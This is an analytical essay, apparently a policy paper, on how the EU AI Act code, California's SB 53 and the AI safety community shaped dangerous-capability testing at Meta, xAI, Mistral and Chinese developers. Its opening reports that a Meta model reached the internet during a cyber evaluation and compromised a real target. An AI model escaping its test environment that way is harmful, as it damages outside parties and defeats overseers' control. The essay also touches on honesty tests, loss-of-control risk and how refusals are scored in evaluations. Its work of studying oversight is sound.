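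Stronger cyber testing also caused an accident. Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive in August that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a cyber evaluation and compromised a real target.

Meta kept publishing evaluation reports after EU enforcement began, and released one with Muse Wonder on 12 October. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered the protections the next day. Publishing these reports therefore looks like a routine for Meta that started before anyone in Europe could fine the company.

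### Five explanations for Meta's change

Meta does not name any law in its new framework, only "evolving regulatory requirements" and "relevant authorities", but the wording is close to California's SB 53 in several places. Meta treats a model as frontier if its training, including later fine-tuning, used at least 10^26 operations, as the statute does. It promises to give authorities summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, which the statute also requires. Meta also describes a future danger in which an AI causes physical harm with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The same phrase appears in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which xAI (2025) quotes in its own framework.

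The threshold alone would be weak evidence of SB 53's influence, because President Biden's revoked order used the same number. The shared phrase and the reporting duty are harder to explain as coincidence. Meta added all of these provisions in the April version, three months after SB 53 took effect.

The framework also resembles the EU code that Meta refused to sign. Meta promises to reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework's adequacy or Meta's adherence to it has been "materially undermined". The code sets the same rule in almost the same words, and Meta's definition of loss of control is close to the code's. One would expect this from a company that rejected the code but knew it still had to comply with the AI Act.

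Meta did not adopt the code's whole list of risks, though. It leaves out harmful manipulation, which the code always includes and SB 53 does not mention. It calls nuclear and radiological weapons an emerging concern that it is not yet ready to assess, although both the code and SB 53 cover them. If European law had dictated Meta's tests, they should have included manipulation. The omission is easier to explain if California's law influenced Meta, or if Meta chose its own subjects and then added legal wording.

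New leaders are another possible reason. In mid-2025 Meta hired Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, as chief AI officer. Under the April framework, the chief AI officer and a director of alignment and risk share authority over deployment, which the earlier version gave to an unnamed "leadership team". Scale AI had worked with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, on the honesty test MASK, which Meta now uses. Meta thus acquired a tie to the safety community after its founding, and this may have brought skills that a legal department could not supply.

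Meta attributes the change to more capable models. Its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) argues for an approach to safety "that scales with the technology" and does not mention regulation. Companies like to present safety work as their own choice, so the omission is only weak evidence against a legal motive. But the staged tests support Meta's account. The framework requires harder exercises once a model does well on simple ones, so a more capable model gets more testing even if the law stays the same.

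The last explanation is that Meta moved away from open release. Meta was known for its Llama models, whose weights anyone could download, but it released Muse Spark only in its own assistant, and later Muse models through a programming interface and subscriptions. Closed release reduces the testing that Meta's framework requires, because Meta does not have to check what users could do by retraining the model. But it also makes a bad result easier to publish, because Meta could add filters to Muse Spark and launch it anyway. The same result would probably have stopped a release with downloadable weights.

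All five changes happened within about a year, so comparing dates cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. The law probably explains much of the framework's form and Meta's promise to publish a report for each model. It explains the depth of the tests less well, since neither SB 53 nor the AI Act prescribes particular tests. Capability and new staff are more likely reasons. Meta published the June report on the Contemplating version even though the risk tiers had not changed, which suggests that it now publishes these reports partly out of routine.

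### xAI's frameworks and the legal calendar

xAI provides better evidence that law matters, because its ties to the safety community are weak. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no sign of a meaningful safety team at the company. If testing depended only on such ties, xAI's record should have stayed about the same.

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing any safety test results. It did so even though it had promised at Seoul to disclose its risk assessments and its owner, Elon Musk, had campaigned for stricter AI regulation for years (Fortune, 2025).

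The EU's duties for new models began on 2 August. On 20 August, xAI (2025) issued a risk management framework, and it published its first model card at about the same time. The company had just signed the code's safety chapter but was also facing public criticism over Grok 4, so the timing has at least two possible explanations. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay published two weeks later, argued that the framework did very little to reduce risk.

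xAI dated its next framework 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. This time the legal motive is explicit. xAI states on the first page that the framework complies with the California law, and copies the law's definition of catastrophic risk into a footnote. It lists four benchmarks for weapons and cyber risks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and Cybench.

The December framework also sets two numerical limits for releasing a model. Grok must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must lie in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. Both limits measure how the model behaves rather than what it is able to do. The first is in effect the same 95 percent refusal rate that China's filing standard requires. xAI set no limit for cyberattacks and relied on refusals instead, because outside assessments had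 found its models less capable than a human professional.

In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported assessments of weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation under the framework, and covered loss of control in a separate section. Within nine months, xAI had gone from publishing no tests of Grok 4 to reporting on four kinds of risk. Its models also improved during that time, but capability alone is a poor explanation for the change, because the company already considered Grok 4 a frontier model when it published no tests.

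By 30 June 2026, a month before the EU could impose fines, xAI (2026) had rewritten its framework around the EU code. The new version adopts the code's four risks, cites the code in footnotes and follows its steps, from identifying a risk to deciding whether it is acceptable. In it, xAI promises "state-of-the-art" evaluations and makes them a condition of public release. This provides, at least on paper, a procedure to connect test results to release decisions, which the institute had criticized xAI for lacking.

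However, the sections on risk no longer contain the two numerical limits or the list of benchmarks. xAI had removed numbers once before, when it dropped the cyber limits in an early draft after Grok 4 exceeded them. xAI may have given the AI Office a fuller version with measurable tiers, as the code requires, but outsiders now have less to check. The company also faces less legal risk under SB 53, because a promise to keep risk "acceptable" is much harder to break than a limit of 1 in 20.

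xAI's description of the danger also changed. In December it rated its models below human professionals at cyberattacks. In June it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help with reconnaissance and with writing exploits. Growing capability may therefore have influenced the new framework too.

All three frameworks appeared within 33 days of one of the legal dates in the table, but three random dates between July 2025 and August 2026 would all do so about 10 percent of the time, because about 46 percent of the days in that period are that close to a legal date. The explicit references to Californian and European law are stronger evidence than the timing.

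xAI has released at least two flagship models since EU enforcement began. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) dates the first to 12 August. The second, Grok 4.7, came with "safety upgrades", according to Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*. An upgrade of that kind may mean that the model refuses more requests, and is not in itself evidence of tests for dangerous abilities.

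### Mistral's signature without a public framework

Mistral signed the whole code the same summer that xAI accepted one chapter, but by June 2026 Mistral had not published a framework. According to the institute, Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them.

Legal exposure may explain the difference from xAI. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion of them for any one token. At roughly six operations per active parameter per token, its training would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 41 trillion tokens. That is a very large but possible amount, and Mistral has not said how many tokens it used. Its description of Large 3 as an ordinary general-purpose model is therefore plausible.

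If that description is right, signing the safety chapter created no duties for Mistral on Large 3, and SB 53 did not apply to the model either. xAI had declared itself subject to the Californian law. Both companies had few ties to the safety community and accepted the same European chapter, but xAI, which had more legal exposure, published far more. A comparison of two companies proves little, but it suggests that signing matters less than whether the duties apply to a company's models.

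Mistral's testing has changed somewhat since June 2026. It let outsiders test Large 4 before releasing the model's weights. The law could explain this. Mistral released Large 4 after fines became possible, and the model is more likely than its predecessor to exceed the EU's computation threshold, since developers tend to use more computation with each generation. But the model's high score on Cybench could also explain the testing, because it would give any developer a reason to look for dangerous uses. If Large 4 does exceed the threshold, Mistral has to give the AI Office a full safety framework, though it could do so without publishing any of it.

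### Keeping a model out of Europe

A developer can also respond to a European deadline by not selling there. In the best-known case, Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold from the EU a coming multimodal Llama model (one that handles images as well as text). Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, but the dispute was about privacy law, particularly whether the General Data Protection Regulation allowed Meta to train on Europeans' public posts.

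The decision shows that Meta was willing to give up European users of a model, which Bradford thought large companies would rarely do. It is not evidence that Meta withheld the model to avoid testing for catastrophic risks, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would not apply for another year and a biological test would not have settled the privacy dispute. Meta also kept its other products on sale in Europe, so the case fits Siegmann and Anderljung's milder prediction that companies will hold back particular products.

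Such decisions can still distort a before-and-after comparison. If a developer kept its least tested models out of Europe, the models sold there would look safer after the deadline even if the developer had run no extra tests. To avoid this, a researcher would have to track all the company's releases worldwide.

### How the index grades changed

The institute's index allows a comparison of more companies, because eight of the nine developers also appeared in the Winter 2025 edition. Meta rose from D to D+, and from sixth place to fourth. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, Z.ai from D to D-, and xAI and DeepSeek from D to F. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba kept their grades.

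Some of these changes are small. OpenAI's overall score is 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Meta's is 1.32, just above the 1.3 needed for a D+. If the institute rounded down in the winter, as it seems to have done in the summer, Meta gained at most 0.32 points and perhaps as little as 0.03. xAI and DeepSeek moved more, falling by at least 0.35 and 0.53 points respectively.

The overall grades also cover much more than testing. The institute added two indicators for the summer edition, one on military use and one on how companies handle serious incidents, so a company could lose points without testing less. OpenAI's overall grade fell even though the institute now ranks it first for risk assessment.

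The lowest grade among these eight companies fell from D- in the winter to F in the summer, while the highest stayed at C+. If new laws had raised the minimum standard for every developer, the lowest grades should have risen. xAI is the most puzzling case, because it did worse while publishing more. The institute graded it on Grok 4.1, not Grok 4.20, and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before xAI rewrote its framework. Reviewers may also have concluded that xAI's new documents changed little in practice, as the paper-compliance account predicts.

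The index's findings on frameworks are more consistent with legal influence. The institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Mistral and the three Chinese developers still had none in June. The five are the companies most clearly exposed to both SB 53 and the strictest part of the AI Act. They are also all American and mostly more capable than the rest, so nationality or capability could explain the pattern instead.

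### Fuller frameworks and weaker promises to stop

The frameworks grew longer, but according to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a dangerous limit. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

Meta published a log of the edits it made to its framework. Between the 2025 and 2026 versions, the instruction for a model at "critical" risk changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the instruction for one at "high" risk changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

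The edits weakened Meta's policy less than their wording suggests. The 2025 version already let Meta release a high-risk model once safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate, and it required Meta to stop developing a critical-risk model only if it could not find adequate safeguards. The new version still forbids continued development until the risk is acceptable. It also puts more models in the upper tiers, because "substantially contribute" is easier to meet than "uniquely enable". But Meta gave up the presumption that it would stop work before looking for safeguards. It published the change on the day it announced its first model in the "high" tier, when the old instruction would have become embarrassing.

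Legal and voluntary commitments can diverge, as Anthropic's did. For SB 53, Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how it assesses models and handles the risks from cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Two months later, it replaced its older voluntary policy with the version that the institute's reviewers criticized as a retreat from its pause commitment. SB 53 does not require any developer to promise a pause.

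SB 53 gives developers a reason to cut any promise from their published frameworks that the statute does not require. Before 2026, breaking a voluntary pledge did some damage to a company's reputation. Now it can also bring a fine if the pledge is in the company's published framework. The order of events fits this explanation, since Anthropic, Meta and xAI all loosened their frameworks within six months of the law taking effect.

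But the retreat began before California's governor signed SB 53. Five months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections. Competition explains that change better than legal caution does, and it also explains why the companies now prefer a joint pause to a unilateral one. The institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development in 2026, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

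The old pledges also became harder to keep as models grew more capable. Promising to stop at a dangerous threshold is easy while every model is far below it. By 2026 several developers could not rule out that their models would help with biological weapons, and honoring a strict pledge would have meant giving up revenue while competitors kept selling.

Developers cut back some voluntary promises but kept or expanded others. Anthropic's current policy includes commitments to outside audits, and Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the risks of using models internally. Developers have promised more testing and documentation, but they have become less willing to say in advance what result would make them stop.

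The law has so far done more to raise the minimum standard for testing and disclosure than to limit the release of risky models. The clearest sign of a higher minimum is that xAI published frameworks and test results it had not produced under a voluntary commitment alone. But SB 53 leaves the decision to release a model with the developer, and under the EU code the developer also makes the first judgment about which risks are acceptable. A company that drops its pledge to pause therefore removes a limit that neither law has fully replaced.

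## Who wrote the tests that the laws require

The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 both expect developers to set thresholds for dangerous abilities and test their models against them. This method began in company policies, and the safety community helped devise it. People from that community later helped draft and promote the laws. The community may therefore influence even developers that have no ties to it.

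### The first frameworks

Anthropic (2023) published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The policy sorts models into levels, loosely based on the US government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model would reach the third level if it made a catastrophic attack substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks do, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing for early signs of self-replication. Testers had to count what the model could do with added tools and extra training, as long as these cost less than 1 percent of what the original training cost. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities.

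In its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR, with originating the approach. ARC Evals and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also advised Anthropic on the self-replication tests. METR published a broader proposal the same month, according to Zhang and colleagues. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, later described a general form of the approach, the "if-then commitment," which requires certain safeguards if a model has a certain dangerous ability. Karnofsky argued that companies could make such commitments without agreeing on how soon catastrophic risks would arrive, and that voluntary policies could serve as prototypes for regulation. So at least some supporters of the approach were thinking about law early on.

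Governments influenced the first framework too. Anthropic wrote that it had followed the spirit of policy proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States. The British government was advocating "responsible capability scaling" at the time, and Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it wanted every frontier developer to adopt such a policy.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published detailed policies. The other 13, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, promised to write policies they did not yet have.

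AGORA's full text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) keeps the main parts of Anthropic's approach. Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk became "intolerable" unless reduced, then assess whether a model had passed or was close to one. If no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold, the company would not develop or release the model.

The companies kept control of the thresholds, though they agreed to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the light requirements appear to reflect negotiations with the companies in the weeks before the summit. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to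 deepen work on severe AI risks*. Neither the EU code nor SB 53 contains a shared threshold for dangerous abilities, so on this point later law followed the companies' version.

### Who drafted the European code

The European Commission had nine independent experts draft the code's safety chapter and published their biographies in *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. At least four had close ties to the AI safety community. Nitarshan Rajkumar co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute, and Alexander Zacherl helped build its technical team. Daniel Privitera runs the KIRA Center, an AI policy nonprofit in Berlin. Markus Anderljung, who had co-written the study of the Brussels effect and AI, had been a deputy director of GovAI, an AI governance research group.

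Yoshua Bengio, who led the work on technical safeguards, also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Privitera was its lead writer. Members from other backgrounds included Marietje Schaake, who had spent ten years in the European Parliament, and Matthias Samwald, a professor at the Medical University of Vienna.

Many other people could comment. Nearly 1,000 attended the opening meeting, and the AI Office received almost 430 consultation submissions. Starting in October 2024, model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs (the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024)). Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, counts more than ten of these workshops and says that every Western frontier developer took part in the process, as did METR and the research organization RAND. Campos praises the "expert-driven process" but, as the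 founder of SaferAI, belongs to the community that supplied many of the experts.

Parts of the code closely resemble the earlier texts. At Seoul, companies agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires risk tiers to be "measurable". In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level before training a model that reached the third, and the code requires at least one tier that the developer's model has not reached. The earlier texts probably influenced the code directly, since METR took part in both efforts. The similar wording alone does not prove that the drafters copied it, because anyone who wants to prepare for future models might write such a rule.

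The code also goes beyond the frameworks of the time. Campos thought its section on deciding whether a risk is acceptable mostly generalized what companies already did. The larger changes were a compulsory list of risks and open-ended tests for dangers nobody had predicted. Companies had previously picked their own risks. Developers also have to estimate how likely and how severe a harm would be.

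The most contested addition was a requirement for outside evaluation. According to CSIS, companies objected that it went further than the AI Act, while Bengio insisted that they should not "grade their own homework". The final text keeps outside evaluators but allows exceptions, which looks like a compromise.

### Who sponsored SB 53

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and placed duties on companies that supply computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. One of them, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, was also a vice-chair for the transparency chapter of the EU code.

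Wiener's next bill, SB 53, had three sponsors, which in California are outside groups that propose or promote a bill. The California Legislature lists them as Encode, which campaigns on AI policy; Secure AI Project, which works on severe risks from advanced AI; and Economic Security California Action. The third sponsor also had other interests. When its affiliate, the Economic Security Project (2025), celebrated the signing, it put the bill's plan for a public computing service first. Labor groups also supported the bill, so the safety community was only part of the coalition.

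The provisions on frontier models had several sources. Encode AI (2025) said that amendments to SB 53 in July 2025 would turn the recommendations of the governor's experts into law. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", referring to promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. Anthropic published its own proposal for a transparency law while legislators were discussing the state bills. It then became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

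Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists late amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed from public view developers' assessments of risks from internal use. CSIS reports that legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation in July and later removed it. Opponents had complained of needless paperwork, exposure of trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws (Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*). The final bill still required developers to set thresholds and assess models against them.

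| | Anthropic's policy (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) | EU code (2025) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote or promoted it | Anthropic, advised by ARC Evals | Two governments, probably in negotiation with companies | Independent experts, with comments from companies and others | Senator Wiener and three sponsoring groups |
| Who sets the thresholds | Anthropic | Each company | Each company | Each company |
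| How it plans ahead | Define level 4 before training a level 3 model | Monitor how close a model is to a threshold | Define a tier the model has not reached and estimate when one will | No specific rule |
| If safeguards fall short | Pause training or delay release | Do not develop or release the model | Do not proceed until the risk is acceptable | Follow the company's own framework |

Anthropic's promise to pause, in the last row, changed the most. It became a general commitment at Seoul and a rule in the EU code, but California made it binding only on companies that put such a promise in their own frameworks.

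### Splitting the community's effect in two

The safety community can affect a developer's testing in two ways:

*total effect = direct effect + effect through law*

The community affects testing directly through its ties to a developer, such as employees who know how to design a biological test. It also influences legal rules, which affects testing at every developer those rules cover.

A comparison can miss the second part, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that without the community's involvement, legislators would have written a law that led every developer to run two dangerous capability evaluations on each new model. Experts from the community persuade them to require five more, and developers run four of the five. A developer with strong ties to the community runs another three whatever the law requires.

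| Tests per model (invented) | Developer without ties | Developer with strong ties |
|---|---|---|
| Law written without the community | 2 | 5 |
| Law written with the community | 6 | 9 |

In this example, only the bottom row actually happens. Without the community, both developers would have run two tests, so its total effect is seven tests for the developer with ties (three directly and four through law) and four for the developer without them. A researcher who compares the two developers finds nine tests against six and concludes that the community adds three. The researcher misses the four added through law because the law raised both developers' totals equally.

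The community's effect on testing through law is how much it changed the law multiplied by how much the law changed testing, which here is 5 × 0.8 = 4. The effect would be zero if experts had changed nothing in the law or if developers had ignored the new rules. The argument therefore requires establishing both that SB 53 changed xAI's behavior and that SB 53 would have been different without its sponsors and the earlier frameworks.

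The split becomes less clear if law and ties strengthen each other's effects. Suppose the developer with strong ties complies with all five added requirements and so runs ten tests instead of nine, for a total gain of eight. Ties then add three tests under the weaker law but four under the stronger one, while the change in law adds four tests without ties but five with them. One can attribute three of the eight tests to ties and five to the law, or four to each, and neither division is more correct.

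xAI is the closest real case to the developer without ties. Its framework for SB 53 lists the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity group SecureBio helped to create. The law gave xAI a reason to describe its testing, and the community had already produced a test it could use. Developers can also borrow from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a free template based mainly on the EU code and secondly on METR's summary of company policies. A developer that fills in this template is relying on the community's work even if it has never hired anyone from it.

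### What legislators might have done alone

The safety community's effect through law depends on what law legislators would have written without the community, which nobody can observe. If developers would have run five tests under that law, rather than the two assumed in the example, the community's effect through law would fall from four tests to one, but the comparison between the two developers would still give three.

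Legislators had their own reasons to act. According to CSIS, safety was a leading concern for many policymakers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the EU hurried to add generative models to its AI Act, which it had drafted before they became popular. OpenAI itself called for governments to license the most powerful models. President Biden's October 2023 executive order set the computing threshold that most American state bills still use. A government worried about weapons or cyberattacks could easily have required tests even if it had never heard of responsible scaling policies.

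CSIS concludes that the rules "evolved together", through overlapping groups of companies, academics and campaigners, some of which shared funders. On this view, influence ran in several directions. The British government encouraged companies to write frameworks, those frameworks informed the Seoul commitments, and the commitments gave later legislators a starting point. The safety community took part throughout, but its influence would be hard to isolate even with access to every draft.

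Article 55 of the AI Act shows roughly what politicians produced before the code's drafters began work. It requires evaluations but sets no capability thresholds. The code added the thresholds, forecasts and outside evaluators. This suggests that public alarm might have been enough to produce a general duty to test, while the experts contributed much of the method. The evidence is imperfect. Safety groups could also have influenced the Act, and legislators may have kept Article 55 general because they expected a code to supply the details.

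Alarm also did not always lead to strict rules. According to CSIS, national governments in the EU were reluctant from the start to regulate frontier developers. In America, the strictest proposals failed, and the ones closest to what companies already did became law.

### Enforcing standards that companies helped to write

This pattern supports a more critical account, in which companies shaped the rules to fit what they already did. A law that requires only what Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing will not make them test more, but they might still welcome it because it burdens weaker rivals. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 fits this account, though it also fits a sincere wish to hold every large developer to the same standard.

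Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies keep their influence after a law passes. The AI Office has wide powers, but providers largely define the central terms of the rules it enforces. Under the code, a company must justify its risk tiers, but it chooses those tiers and largely decides how much justification to give.

Martino Lena's clearest example concerns OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is a cautious choice because it makes the model look more dangerous. Another company could count refusals as failures and report a lower score for an equally capable model. Unless both companies disclosed how they counted refusals, the AI Office might think the second model was safer. Martino Lena argues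 that more experts would not settle how to count them, because the choice depends partly on which error a company would rather make.

California has a similar problem. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. They also found that several companies measure a model's risk relative to competitors' models. If each company accepts a little more risk whenever a rival does, they can all comply with their own standards while the industry becomes less safe. The EU code's "state of the art" requirement offers some protection against this, but only if researchers outside the companies keep developing better tests.

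The main reply is that even a standard written by companies works differently once it is law, because the AI Act adds penalties that voluntary commitments lacked. Many developers had not adopted voluntary standards. Zhang and colleagues found that eight of the 20 companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments had not published the framework they promised. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies did best at labeling AI-generated content and worst at protecting model weights.

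The law also lets the AI Office check a company's tests. The office can ask how the company scored refusals, or run the test itself and score them differently, which it could not do under the Seoul commitments. This scrutiny may be the law's main effect on companies that were already testing carefully. The law can also require other companies to run the tests.

These replies are strongest where the rules go beyond what companies were already doing, as with open-ended testing in the EU code. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary published in AI Frontiers two days after the code, expects it to push frontier companies toward safer practices. The replies are weaker for SB 53, since legislators removed compulsory outside evaluation and left the thresholds to each developer. As a middle course for the EU, Martino Lena proposes that the regulator keep a public list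 of the points at which developers have to make such judgments. Companies could still choose for themselves, but would have to record each choice in a form that the AI Office could compare across the industry.

### China, where content control came first

China's example suggests what a government may require when the safety community has little part in writing the law. Its filing rules also date from the wave of concern that followed ChatGPT, but they led to tests of content rather than of catastrophic risks. Zhang and colleagues cite research that finds that China's AI rules share an emphasis on content safety and that controlling information is the government's top concern.

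This weakens the claim that alarm after ChatGPT's release would have produced similar tests anywhere. The claim could still hold for Europe and America, whose governments had no comparable system of content control to extend. Chinese regulators probably wrote the rules they wanted, and a larger safety community might not have changed their priorities.

The community's methods reached China by other routes. Elmgren and colleagues say that the safety commitments Chinese companies signed in December 2024 closely mirror those from Seoul. Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework also resembles Western ones. Both the commitments and the framework are voluntary. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. They also cite a comparison of more than 40 policy documents, which found that Chinese developers acknowledged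 tests for dangerous capabilities but had not adopted them systematically.

Where the law does not require these tests, whether a developer runs them depends more on its own ties, its foreign customers and how dangerous its models have become. Z.ai and MiniMax restricted or delayed models after finding strong cyber abilities, so developers can notice an obvious danger without a law written by the safety community. Biological risks may be easier to overlook, because a company is less likely to discover them by accident while improving a model's coding.

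If Chinese regulators added a biological test to the filing, the community could influence companies through law in China too, because the test would apply even to companies with no ties to the people who designed it.
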